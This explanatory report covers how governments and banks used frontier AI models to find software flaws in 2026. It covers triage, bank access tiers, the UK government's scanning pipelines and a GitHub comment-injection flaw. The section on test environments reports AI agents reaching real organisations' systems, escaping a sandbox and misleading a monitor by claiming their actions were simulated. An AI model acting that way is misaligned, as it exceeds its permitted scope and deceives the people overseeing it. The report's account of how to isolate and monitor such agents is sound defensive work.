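# How governments and banks test critical software for flaws that AI can find

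## Software flaws, the tests for them, and what AI changed in 2026

Since April 2026, governments, banks and financial supervisors (the public authorities that oversee banks) have been using AI models to search critical software for security flaws, so they can fix the flaws before attackers find them. Critical software means programs that run services many people depend on at once, such as payments, tax collection and hospital records. An organised search of this kind across many systems is called a *sweep*. Security testing is decades old, but general-purpose AI models can now find serious flaws in widely used programs, and write working attacks on them, with almost no expert help.

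### From coding mistake to installed patch

Suppose a supplier sells a payment service to several dozen banks. One function in the service takes an account number and an amount and repeats an earlier payment. The code checks that the person making the request has logged in, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the account belongs to that person. For two years this does no harm, because only the banks' branch software calls the function, and that software always fills in the right account. Then the supplier opens the function to the banks' mobile apps, and a customer who alters the app's request can spend a stranger's money. The mistake has become a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend.

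Real flaws can have the same history. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a video library used in many other programs. The underlying mistake dates from 2003. A rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, which remained for 16 years.

An *exploit* is a working method or program that makes use of a vulnerability. Here it would be a short script that sends altered requests. A vulnerability is a *zero-day* while the supplier has no fix for it, usually because the supplier does not know of it. In *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher who notices the flaw tells the supplier first, and the public only when a fix is ready. The researcher's report is at first only a *finding*, a suspected vulnerability that may prove harmless or false. *Triage* is deciding which findings are real, how serious they are and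 which to fix first. The supplier then writes a *patch*, a change to the code that fixes the flaw. Here one added line would be enough, to check that the customer who has logged in owns the account.

After the supplier releases the patch, each bank remains vulnerable until it installs it. The release also adds to the risk in the meantime, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see which check was missing. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, call the time between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap". An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some owners have not yet patched. Much of the real-world harm from software flaws comes from N-days.

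Installing a patch takes longer than it may seem. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) lists what a company needs: a complete and current inventory of its devices and applications, enough trained staff to test the patch and roll it out in time, and a record of where the patch has gone. A bank that needs three weeks for this can switch off repeat payments in the meantime, or put a filter in front of the service that rejects suspicious requests. Such a safeguard, which stops attackers from using a vulnerability that is still in the code, is a *compensating control*. *Remediation* means removing the vulnerability or making it unusable, by a patch or otherwise. The *exposure window* is the time during which attackers can exploit the vulnerability and the owner has not yet remediated it.

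### How testers found flaws before

The payment flaw could slip past all the usual methods, for different reasons.

Pattern scanners are programs that search source code for constructions that experts know to be dangerous, such as text from a user that runs straight into a database command. They use few enough resources to run on every change. A general-purpose scanner would miss the flaw in the payment function, though, because the flaw is a missing line and the scanner has no rule that the function needs it. Scanners also raise false alarms, and people who have to read hundreds of them start to skim.

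*Fuzzing* feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. It works well on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it. It is much less effective on logic flaws because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, the program never takes an obviously forbidden step that a tool could spot. The payment service, for example, would make the payment without crashing. Fuzzing can also miss crashes with rare triggers. The FFmpeg flaw needs a single video frame with 65,536 separate parts, where real video has a handful, and automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

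A human reviewer who has some idea of what a function is for can notice a missing check. But few people have the skill, and they spend little time on old code that works. Anthropic's researchers found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, that gave any outsider full control of an affected machine. They concluded that a model can go through even the files that people skip, assuming someone has already checked them.

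In a penetration test, hired specialists attack the running system as an intruder would. This shows what an attacker can do and finds configuration errors that don't appear in the source code. But the test lasts only days or weeks and covers only the systems in the contract. If the testers never try to repeat a payment from someone else's account, a clean report doesn't show whether the system has that flaw.

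Once a flaw in published software is known, it normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw, and a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score approaches 10 when a flaw is easy to exploit, requires no special access and would do severe damage; 9 and above counts as critical. The score doesn't reflect any one bank's situation, so a 9.8 on an isolated machine may matter less than a 6 in the public payment service. For that reason, many organisations also consult a much shorter US list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which holds flaws that attackers have actually used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started it in 2021 and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date. Flaws in code that a bank wrote only for itself normally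 appear in neither the CVE list nor the CISA catalogue, so they have no public number or score.

In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (which central banks own), Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) counted about seven critical CVEs a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They warn against attributing the jump to AI alone, since the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws.

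### What a frontier model adds

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from the AI company Anthropic, set off the events of 2026. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model little instruction beyond a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to test it, and either reported that it had found nothing or produced a bug report with a demonstration. To spread the work, the researchers had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and started with the files ranked 5. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old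 flaw that let an outsider crash the machine remotely.

For the payment flaw, the most important difference is that a model can compare what code does with what it is meant to do. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could do this reliably, and that it found several ways around logins in web applications by working from the principle that a login function should admit only authorised users. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on memory errors, because a standard tool can confirm whether a memory error is real, but no such tool exists for logic flaws. Outsiders could not check the web application flaws either, because none of those the team had reported was patched at the time and the team therefore published no details that would have allowed it.

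In a bank, the check may also be missing because the developers of the mobile gateway and those of the payment service each assume that the other program verifies who owns the account. Each program looks reasonable by itself. A model that has both *repositories* (the stores of each program's source code and its history) can in principle follow the account number from the app to the ledger. The April results are only indirect evidence of this, because most of them concern a single program. In one case, though, the researchers and the model combined flaws in a web browser with others in the operating system beneath it, so that just visiting a web page would have given an attacker control of the machine.

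That case also shows how minor flaws can combine into a serious one. The core of the Linux operating system sits at a random place in memory, so an attacker who has found a way to write to memory does not know where to aim. A second flaw that only leaks information, which a busy team might leave until next year, reveals the location. The researchers had nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws to go from ordinary user access to full control. A team that ranks flaws one at a time will therefore sometimes rank them wrongly. Several thousand scans also found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model could not turn any of them into a working attack because Linux's layered defences held.

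A repeated experiment on the Firefox browser shows how abrupt the change was. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These are Anthropic's own figures, but the UK government's AI Security Institute also found an improvement when it tested the model on hacking exercises. Aldasoro and colleagues report a 68.6% success rate on the expert-level exercises, higher than any earlier model's. The institute added that its simulated networks had no active defenders, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

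### April to June 2026

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public. It instead gave access to the 11 outside launch partners in Project Glasswing and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It reasoned that defenders needed a head start. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the software's owners had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their main worry had been the model's ability to assemble separate pieces into a complete attack.

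The head start over other developers was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks, and it scored 71.4% on the same expert-level exercises.

Also on 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury at short notice. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs; JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Regulators class all the banks summoned as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could endanger the wider financial system. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House economic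 adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. Hassett said its purpose was to make sure the bankers were aware of the risks. None of Anthropic's published examples concerned a financial institution's own systems, so the officials were acting on what the model could do to software in general. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders that Friday, and supervisors made detailed demands later.

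On 22 June the heads of six cyber security agencies broadened the warning. The agencies belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They asked leaders to disconnect systems that need no outside connection, patch faster, deal with software that suppliers no longer support, restrict who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for breaches. They said none of this advice was new, but that there was now little time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

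Models have improved considerably since then. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. However, Thesis9 notes in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

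### Why finance and government are special cases

Any company with software has these problems, but banks and governments have them in a combination that is hard to manage, partly because their code is old. Some of their programs have been running for decades, and the people who wrote them have retired. If the supplier no longer supports a system, a flaw found in it may never be patched. *Cyber chief*, a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the phrase "tech on the cheap" for the habits that left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses for AI to uncover.

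When banks share a supplier, one flaw in its software can expose them all. In the invented payment service, one missing line exposed several dozen banks on the same day. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) treats this as the central worry for financial stability because common providers widen the "blast radius" of a breach and let an attack spread quickly. Sharing a supplier also weakens each bank's incentive to look for flaws, since a bank that pays to examine the supplier's code bears the whole cost while every other customer gains from the repair. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore expect firms to search and disclose too little, and they see a case for coordinated scanning.

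Governments and banks also have to keep their services running. Unlike a shop's website, a payment system can't shut down for an evening to install a patch without leaving wages unpaid and purchases stuck. If a state benefits system goes down, the people who depend on it have no other provider. A faulty patch can do as much damage as an attacker, and disruptions in tightly connected payment and trading systems can be hard to detect and reverse. Operators therefore test each patch carefully and wait for a quiet period to install it, which leaves the flaw open to attack in the meantime.

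## Choosing the systems, the model and the test environment

### Which systems to scan first

A large bank or ministry runs far more programs than it can examine at once. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) identifies confirming, reporting and patching flaws after a scan as the bottleneck. If a team starts with unimportant programs, the few people who can make repairs may still be busy with minor flaws when a serious one turns up elsewhere.

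Four factors mainly decide which systems are tested first: exposure to the internet, importance, age, and the number of other systems or organisations that depend on the program. An outsider can attack an exposed system without first getting into the internal network. Importance depends on what stops if the system fails. Old systems are harder to repair, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) tells organisations to deal with unsupported ones and to limit what they connect to the internet. Anthropic considered both importance and dependence when it picked new Glasswing members in June 2026. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

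Suppose a bank gives four systems between 1 and 3 points on each count. The systems and scores here are invented.

| System | Exposure | Importance | Age | Dependents | Total | Total with exposure doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service, open to mobile apps | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Central ledger from the 1980s, internal only | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Page where customers upload loan documents, no longer supported | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
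| Branch finder on the public website | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The payment service ties with the ledger for first place on the plain total. Doubling the points for exposure puts the payment service alone in first place and moves the upload page ahead of the ledger. That order makes sense if the internal network is well divided, because an attacker who breaks into the upload page still can't easily reach the ledger. On a poorly divided network, the ledger is almost as exposed as the upload page, so its score of 1 is too low. The branch finder would also move up if it shared a server with the customer login. The scores are only as good as the bank's inventory of how its systems connect, and they are useful mainly because they make the team explain why one system goes before another.

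Recent changes should also count when choosing which systems to test. The invented payment flaw did no harm until the supplier opened an old function to mobile apps, and a ranking by age alone would have put that service near the bottom.

### What the model gets to see

A tester can give the model a program's source code, the compiled program (the machine-readable form that customers receive) or access to the running service. Anthropic expected Glasswing members to test in all three ways.

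Source code gives the model the most information, especially if it covers both the mobile gateway and the payment service. A compiled program lacks the comments and names that programmers wrote in the source code, so the model first has to work out what each part does. The bank may have only the compiled program, because suppliers often don't share their source code. Even then, the licence may forbid the bank to take the program apart. A running service also shows how the system is configured, but it's the riskiest to test because a successful test of the payment flaw moves money.

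Public code is legally the easiest to start with, since anyone may read it and sending it to a model provider reveals nothing secret. Attackers can scan it just as easily, which is a reason to test it soon. For closed code, testers also need to consider what data the provider keeps. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which sets out the rules for its restricted access scheme, requires participants to accept data retention so that the company can look for misuse. Organisations with an exemption can use the models internally without retention, and Anthropic is preparing an option to store the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. A bank that can't use any of these arrangements has to leave its closed code out of the scan or use another model.

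Governments also have their own secrecy rules. Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), which sets security policy for federal agencies, has an October 2025 advisory on using generative AI with information marked OFFICIAL, its label for routine government business. An agency can't assume that this advice covers code with a higher marking. Repositories often contain sensitive data by accident, such as passwords in old versions of a file or real customer records among the test data. Whatever the rules, the team should remove this data before sending any code to the model, and replace any password it finds.

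An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, avoids the problem because it can run on the bank's own machines. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, wrote in April that such models were already useful for finding flaws. It said researchers had used inexpensive open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for doing so (ASD, 2026).

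### Who had the strongest models in 2026

Most banks had little choice of model at first, since JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners. On 1 May Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access (Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

European banks were worse placed. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* reports that none of them was on the list in late May, and that talks between the European Union and Anthropic had stalled just as the European Central Bank was calling in its banks to discuss the danger. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to manage technology risk and submit to tests, but gives them no right to any particular tool. American banks had no such right either, as access was a commercial decision by Anthropic. In Britain, The Paypers reported that the company's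 regional head had promised to extend access to UK financial institutions, but at the end of May Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said the banks had still not worked it out.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them suppliers whose code others rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, had also received access. Broadridge, which supplies technology to much of the financial industry, joined the same month. A small bank can benefit more from its supplier's membership than from its own, because the supplier can repair the shared program for every customer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying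 for places and notes that the AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

Those who had access could also lose it. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and from Fable 5, a public version that blocks high-risk security work. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. Other Anthropic models kept working, so a bank with a second model ready could carry on testing.

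By June, OpenAI was also vetting researchers and organisations and giving them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. The Stack reported that in August it introduced two levels of its Daybreak programme. Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Red adds models trained for attack simulation. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers, with the rest due to get it in the following weeks. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that, according to OpenAI, researchers used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, over five times as many as in a July study with an earlier model. Google's scheme, Fairwind, lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions.

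### What is available in December 2026

Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models in two steps. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos 5 on their own code through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that most of the risk comes from direct access, where a user can steer the model towards an attack, and much less from a tool that returns only a list of findings and suggested patches. In October, the company replaced Glasswing and an older vetting scheme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members move into the top tier.

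| Route | Who can use it | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general models | Any customer | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts |
| Claude Security | Enterprise customers | Scanning their own code; the customer sees only findings and patches |
| Anthropic, Defense tier | Vetted organisations and individuals | Confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
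| Anthropic, Red Team tier | Vetted organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized tier | Organisations vetted with the US government, up to 25 users each | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Vetted individuals, companies and governments | Reviewing code, analysing malware, investigating incidents |
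| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Separately approved customers | Simulated attacks, advanced vulnerability research |

The general models are the least predictable for this purpose. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says their safeguards block most cyber work but allow ordinary code review, so a scan may stop when the model tries to prove that a flaw is real. For most banks, the options to consider are in the middle of the table. Anthropic recommends its Defense tier to most operators of critical infrastructure and aims to decide on applications within two days. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* likewise tells most companies to start with Blue.

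A small bank can therefore get a very strong model to read its code, which it couldn't do in May. The higher tiers are still hard to reach. For the Red Team tier, an in-house team must name its leader, document the bank's security programme and prove its skill, for example with professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but demand has made the wait longer. A bank that hires outside testers can't apply on their behalf. The testing firm needs its own place in the scheme and approval to serve clients. Banks without skilled testers on staff will depend partly on what larger banks and suppliers choose to share.

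### The Australian advice to fix the basics first

Australia's Department of Home Affairs told federal agencies in PSPF Advisory 001-2026 that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that agencies must follow the advisory, which refers them to existing rules. These include the Essential Eight, a government list of basic defences such as prompt patching. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* (2026) calls such fundamentals the government's most effective defence and warns of a "vulnerability storm", in which AI makes known flaws and old systems more dangerous. New Zealand adopted the text almost unchanged in June, in NCSC's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026).

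This argument has merit because agencies mostly run software that other people wrote. They can't repair it themselves, so they depend on installing the supplier's patches quickly, which Australia's auditors had already found some agencies slow to do. A scan that adds several hundred findings to an existing backlog does not make such an agency safer. The AI test incidents of 2026 also support the argument. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that when Claude models got into real organisations by mistake, they relied on weak passwords and services that required no login, and used no complex flaws.

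Prompt patching doesn't help against a flaw that nobody has found, and no supplier is looking for flaws in code that an agency wrote itself. Early access to a strong model matters most in these cases. Anthropic argued in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards, so defenders should search while they were ahead. Anthropic has an interest in selling that access, but ASD, which does not, had reached a similar view in April. It no longer considered it safe to assume that attackers would be many months behind, and it advised organisations to use AI to find flaws as well as fixing the basics. It cited Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which in a single release had fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. By July, Glasswing members had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, though nobody knows how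 many of these vulnerabilities attackers would have found.

The two positions are closer than they look. The Australian advisory does not forbid AI, and the accompanying guidance treats it as a medium-term step, after agencies have dealt with their configurations and old systems. Canada's cyber agency takes part in Glasswing but still calls basic hygiene an organisation's most powerful advantage. The advice to fix the basics first suits an agency that buys nearly all its software. A bank or tax authority with millions of lines of its own code could take years to complete the basics, and it can scan one important repository in the meantime without delaying its patching. It also does not need the best model to begin. When the UK government scanned its own code, it found that the design of the *pipeline*, the fixed sequence of tools, model calls and human checks, mattered more than the model.

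### Setting up the test environment

A model that tests software needs to run commands as well as read. In 2026 several such agents reached systems they were not meant to access. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security exercises built by an outside partner. The models' prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incident happened in January. Anthropic discovered the first three only in July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its own models and Anthropic reviewed 141,006 old test runs.

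In these exercises, the model was told to break in and its usual safeguards were off. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A scan that only reads source code carries much less risk. A bank's penetration test is more like the exercises that went wrong, because it also tells a model with reduced safeguards to attack.

*Isolation* would have prevented all four incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks outside testers to run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment connected only to the model, and to have this verified before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. This step is a response to the OpenAI case, where the sandbox had no open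 connection but the models escaped through an unknown flaw in it.

The task also needs careful wording. None of the four prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone has configured the network wrongly, "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake ones. In one exercise the invented target had the same name as a real company's website, so testers should also check that invented names don't belong to real organisations. An agent whose target is offline tends to look for another way to finish, and in one incident the model had tried to abort and couldn't. A bank's testers should confirm that the target is running, accept "found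 nothing" as an answer and give the agent a way to stop.

Logs are of limited use if people read them months later. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also tested a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, but it missed the most serious incident because the model's claims that everything was simulated misled it. A bank should therefore record network traffic and commands separately from the model's own account of its actions. Newer models behave better, but they still need these checks. In a simulated repeat of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which is useful as an additional safeguard.

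The *credentials* for a test are the keys to the model and the agent's accounts on the target. The keys should stay outside the sandbox, so that the agent can't read or leak them. Anthropic requires customers in its restricted tiers to replace such keys at least every seven days, and its Defense tier will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026. The accounts should be test accounts with invented customers and no access to real money. For a code scan, a read-only copy of the repository is enough.

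A *spending limit* keeps testing within budget. Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview was $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text). At those prices, a run that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $75, and a thousand such runs cost $75,000. An agent that gets stuck and keeps trying can use many times its share of the budget. The runs in the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a cap on time or money per run would also have given someone a chance to check what the agent was doing.

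Finally, someone has to give permission before an agent tests a live system. For its Red Team tier, Anthropic requires in-house and government teams to confirm that a person with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A bank can approve tests on its own servers, but the payment supplier must approve tests on the supplier's, and a cloud provider may have its own conditions. The scheme prohibits attacks that overload a service or destroy data, even with the owner's consent. Most flaws don't require a live test. The bank can show that the ownership check is missing by repeating a payment between two invented customers on a copy of the payment service. It can then keep the live system for what it can't test on a copy, such as whether the filter in front of the real service would have stopped the request.

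## How the UK government scanned its own code

The best-documented search of government code took place in Britain. It began as a month-long pilot in nine public organisations and had reached 18 departments by October 2026. Most public information about the method comes from *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study that the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on 12 June 2026. The two bodies jointly run the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which led the pilot.

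The pilot was part of the Government Cyber Action Plan, which ministers launched in January after several damaging attacks on public services. UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), the statement that introduced the plan, cites an attack on Synnovis, which supplies pathology services to the National Health Service. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and contributed to a patient's death.

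### The design of the first pilot

The teams met in person every week for a hackathon, where they built and tried out software together. The centre gave them access to frontier models, and specialists from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute worked with them. Each team chose its own methods and built its own tools. Every week the organisers noted what had worked and built on it.

This helps teams find a workable method quickly, because a bad idea wastes only a week, but it makes methods hard to compare, because teams that meet every week borrow ideas from each other.

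The teams scanned only public repositories. *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) explains that since 2017, British public bodies have generally had to publish the code they develop. According to the case study, published code has already passed extensive checks, so a department can send it to a model provider with little further review. The pilot therefore avoided most of the secrecy and data retention problems of closed code. But its results may not apply to closed code, which outsiders have had no chance to examine.

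### A chain of six agents

One team put each repository through six AI agents in sequence: triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent read the previous one's work and challenged it. The case study names the stages but doesn't define them, so their descriptions in the table are inferred from the names and common practice in security reviews.

| Stage | Receives | Passes on | Meant to catch |
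|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | The repository | A list of suspicious places in the code | Files that don't merit a closer look |
| Validator | The list | Suspicions that match the actual code | Misread or invented code |
| Auditor | The suspicions that remain | The same, with notes on nearby safeguards | Checks elsewhere that make a flaw harmless |
| Tracer | The auditor's notes | The route from an outsider's input to the flaw | Flaws that no outsider can reach |
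| Judge | The evidence for and against | A decision and a severity rating | Exaggerated claims |
| Summary | The judge's decisions | A short report for a person | Duplicates and unclear explanations |

In the invented payment service, the triage agent might flag the function that repeats payments, because it moves money from whatever account the request specifies. The validator would confirm that the function doesn't check who owns the account. The auditor would look for that check elsewhere in the repository, and the tracer would work out whether an outsider can choose the account number. But if the agents have only the payment service's repository, they can't see whether the mobile gateway checks who owns the account, so the judge has to guess.

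In one real case the chain downgraded a finding after it established that a backup was in place. A scanner that looked only at the faulty lines would have reported the flaw at full severity, and someone would have had to find the backup by hand. The chain didn't escalate anything by itself. A member of the team checked every line, confirmed again that the flaw was exposed, and dealt with the false alarms.

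The design can miss real flaws, though. The later agents mostly remove findings, so they probably won't catch a flaw that the triage agent overlooks, and they will wrongly remove some that it finds. If each of the four agents from validator to judge wrongly dropped 5% of the real flaws it received, about 81 of every 100 real flaws sent to the validator would reach the summary. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes, which would make the six agents less reliable than six independent checks.

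### Scanners first, then a model

Another team began with four conventional tools. Gitleaks searches for passwords and keys that programmers have left in a repository. Trivy looks for components with known vulnerabilities and for unsafe settings. Semgrep scans code for specified patterns, and Hadolint checks the files that specify how to package a program for a server. All four are deterministic, meaning they give the same output whenever they run on the same code with the same rules. The team combined the tools' results into one ranked document.

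Three model stages followed. In the discovery stage, a model received the ranked document and the source code. It used the scanner results as leads and checked the code against two standard references, OWASP's list of common web application weaknesses and CWE, a catalogue of types of software flaw. It looked for what the scanners had missed or got wrong, and passed on individual findings.

The chain-investigation stage tried to combine those findings into attack paths, with a separate agent for each path. It looked for minor flaws that become serious together. Suppose Gitleaks finds the password of a test account in an old file, and the discovery stage finds an internal page that shows customer records to anyone who has logged in. Either flaw alone might be left until next year. But if the test account still works on the real service, anyone who reads the old file can log in and see the records.

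The last stage, triage, confirmed which of the findings and paths were viable. It was meant to rule out attacks that look plausible in a report but would fail against the program.

The scanners use few resources, and their ranked leads give the model a place to start. But the model may then concentrate on code near those leads and miss flaws elsewhere. For example, the scanners would not flag the missing check in the payment service. The model could still find it during the discovery stage, since both references cover missing access checks, but only if it reads well beyond the scanners' list.

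### Written instructions that others can reuse

Another department wrote five "Skills" for Anthropic's Claude models. A Skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with small programs attached, that the model loads when a task requires it. The five Skills condensed an audit of hundreds of services across the organisation into steps that other people could repeat. Each covered a different domain, but the case study doesn't list them.

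A Skill for logins, for example, might specify which login system the department uses, where its services normally check permissions, and how to report a service that doesn't check them there. The model receives those instructions with the repository and returns findings in the same form every time. This is meant to prevent inconsistent scans of similar services when two people write their own prompts and one might forget to ask about permissions.

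Consistent instructions also repeat their mistakes, so if the login Skill omits a type of flaw, every scan that uses it will tend to miss that type. Instructions based on an earlier audit are also likely to be better at finding the kinds of flaws that audit found than at finding new kinds.

### What £13,000 paid for

The nine organisations reported 407 findings. The critical ones could have let attackers bypass a login, reach data they should not see or run their own code on government machines. The departments already knew about some of the flaws and had compensating controls for them, but others were new. According to the case study, the models also traced flaws from one service into another. This is more direct evidence than Anthropic's April results, but the case study doesn't describe an example.

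The organisations had fixed all the critical weaknesses by the time the case study appeared, and they had seen no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Whether they could have detected exploitation depends on how long each organisation keeps its logs and what it records in them. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, wrote that the government had patched hundreds of vulnerabilities, which goes further than the case study. The case study states that departments patched the critical and high-risk flaws they judged exploitable, but not how many there were or what happened to the rest.

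Running the model cost £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding. That is very cheap for security work, but it leaves out the time of the teams at the weekly events, the specialists who helped them, and the people who checked and repaired the code. If each finding took two hours to check at £60 an hour, checking all 407 would cost almost £49,000 before repairs, nearly four times as much as the tokens.

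The count also includes flaws that the departments already knew about and had under control. If 40 of the 407 had been both new and serious (an invented figure, since nobody has published the real one), each would have cost £325 in tokens, which is still low compared with a hired tester's day rate. So the pilot is good evidence that token costs need not stop a department from scanning its public code, but it doesn't show how much a department would have to spend in total to become safer.

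### A stranger's comment that could run as code

The case study describes one critical flaw in detail. It was in an old automated process attached to a repository that supports a key government digital service.

The repository was on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. An outsider who wants to change public code there submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that other people can comment on and the owners can accept or reject. The GitHub Actions feature automatically runs jobs, such as tests or the installation of a new version, when something happens in the repository. These jobs run on a machine called a runner and often have access to keys that let them change code or reach other systems.

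GitHub restricts what a pull request from an unknown contributor can trigger, but those restrictions didn't apply here because a comment started the job. The job then used text from the comment in a step that could execute it, so a stranger could have run their own code on the runner by writing a suitable comment.

From there, an attacker might have taken the keys available to the job, including the one it used to act on GitHub. With those keys, they could have interfered with proposed changes, approved other automated jobs or made themselves a trusted contributor. The case study doesn't state that an attacker could have reached citizens' data this way. The main risk was to the repository, where an attacker might then have changed the service's code.

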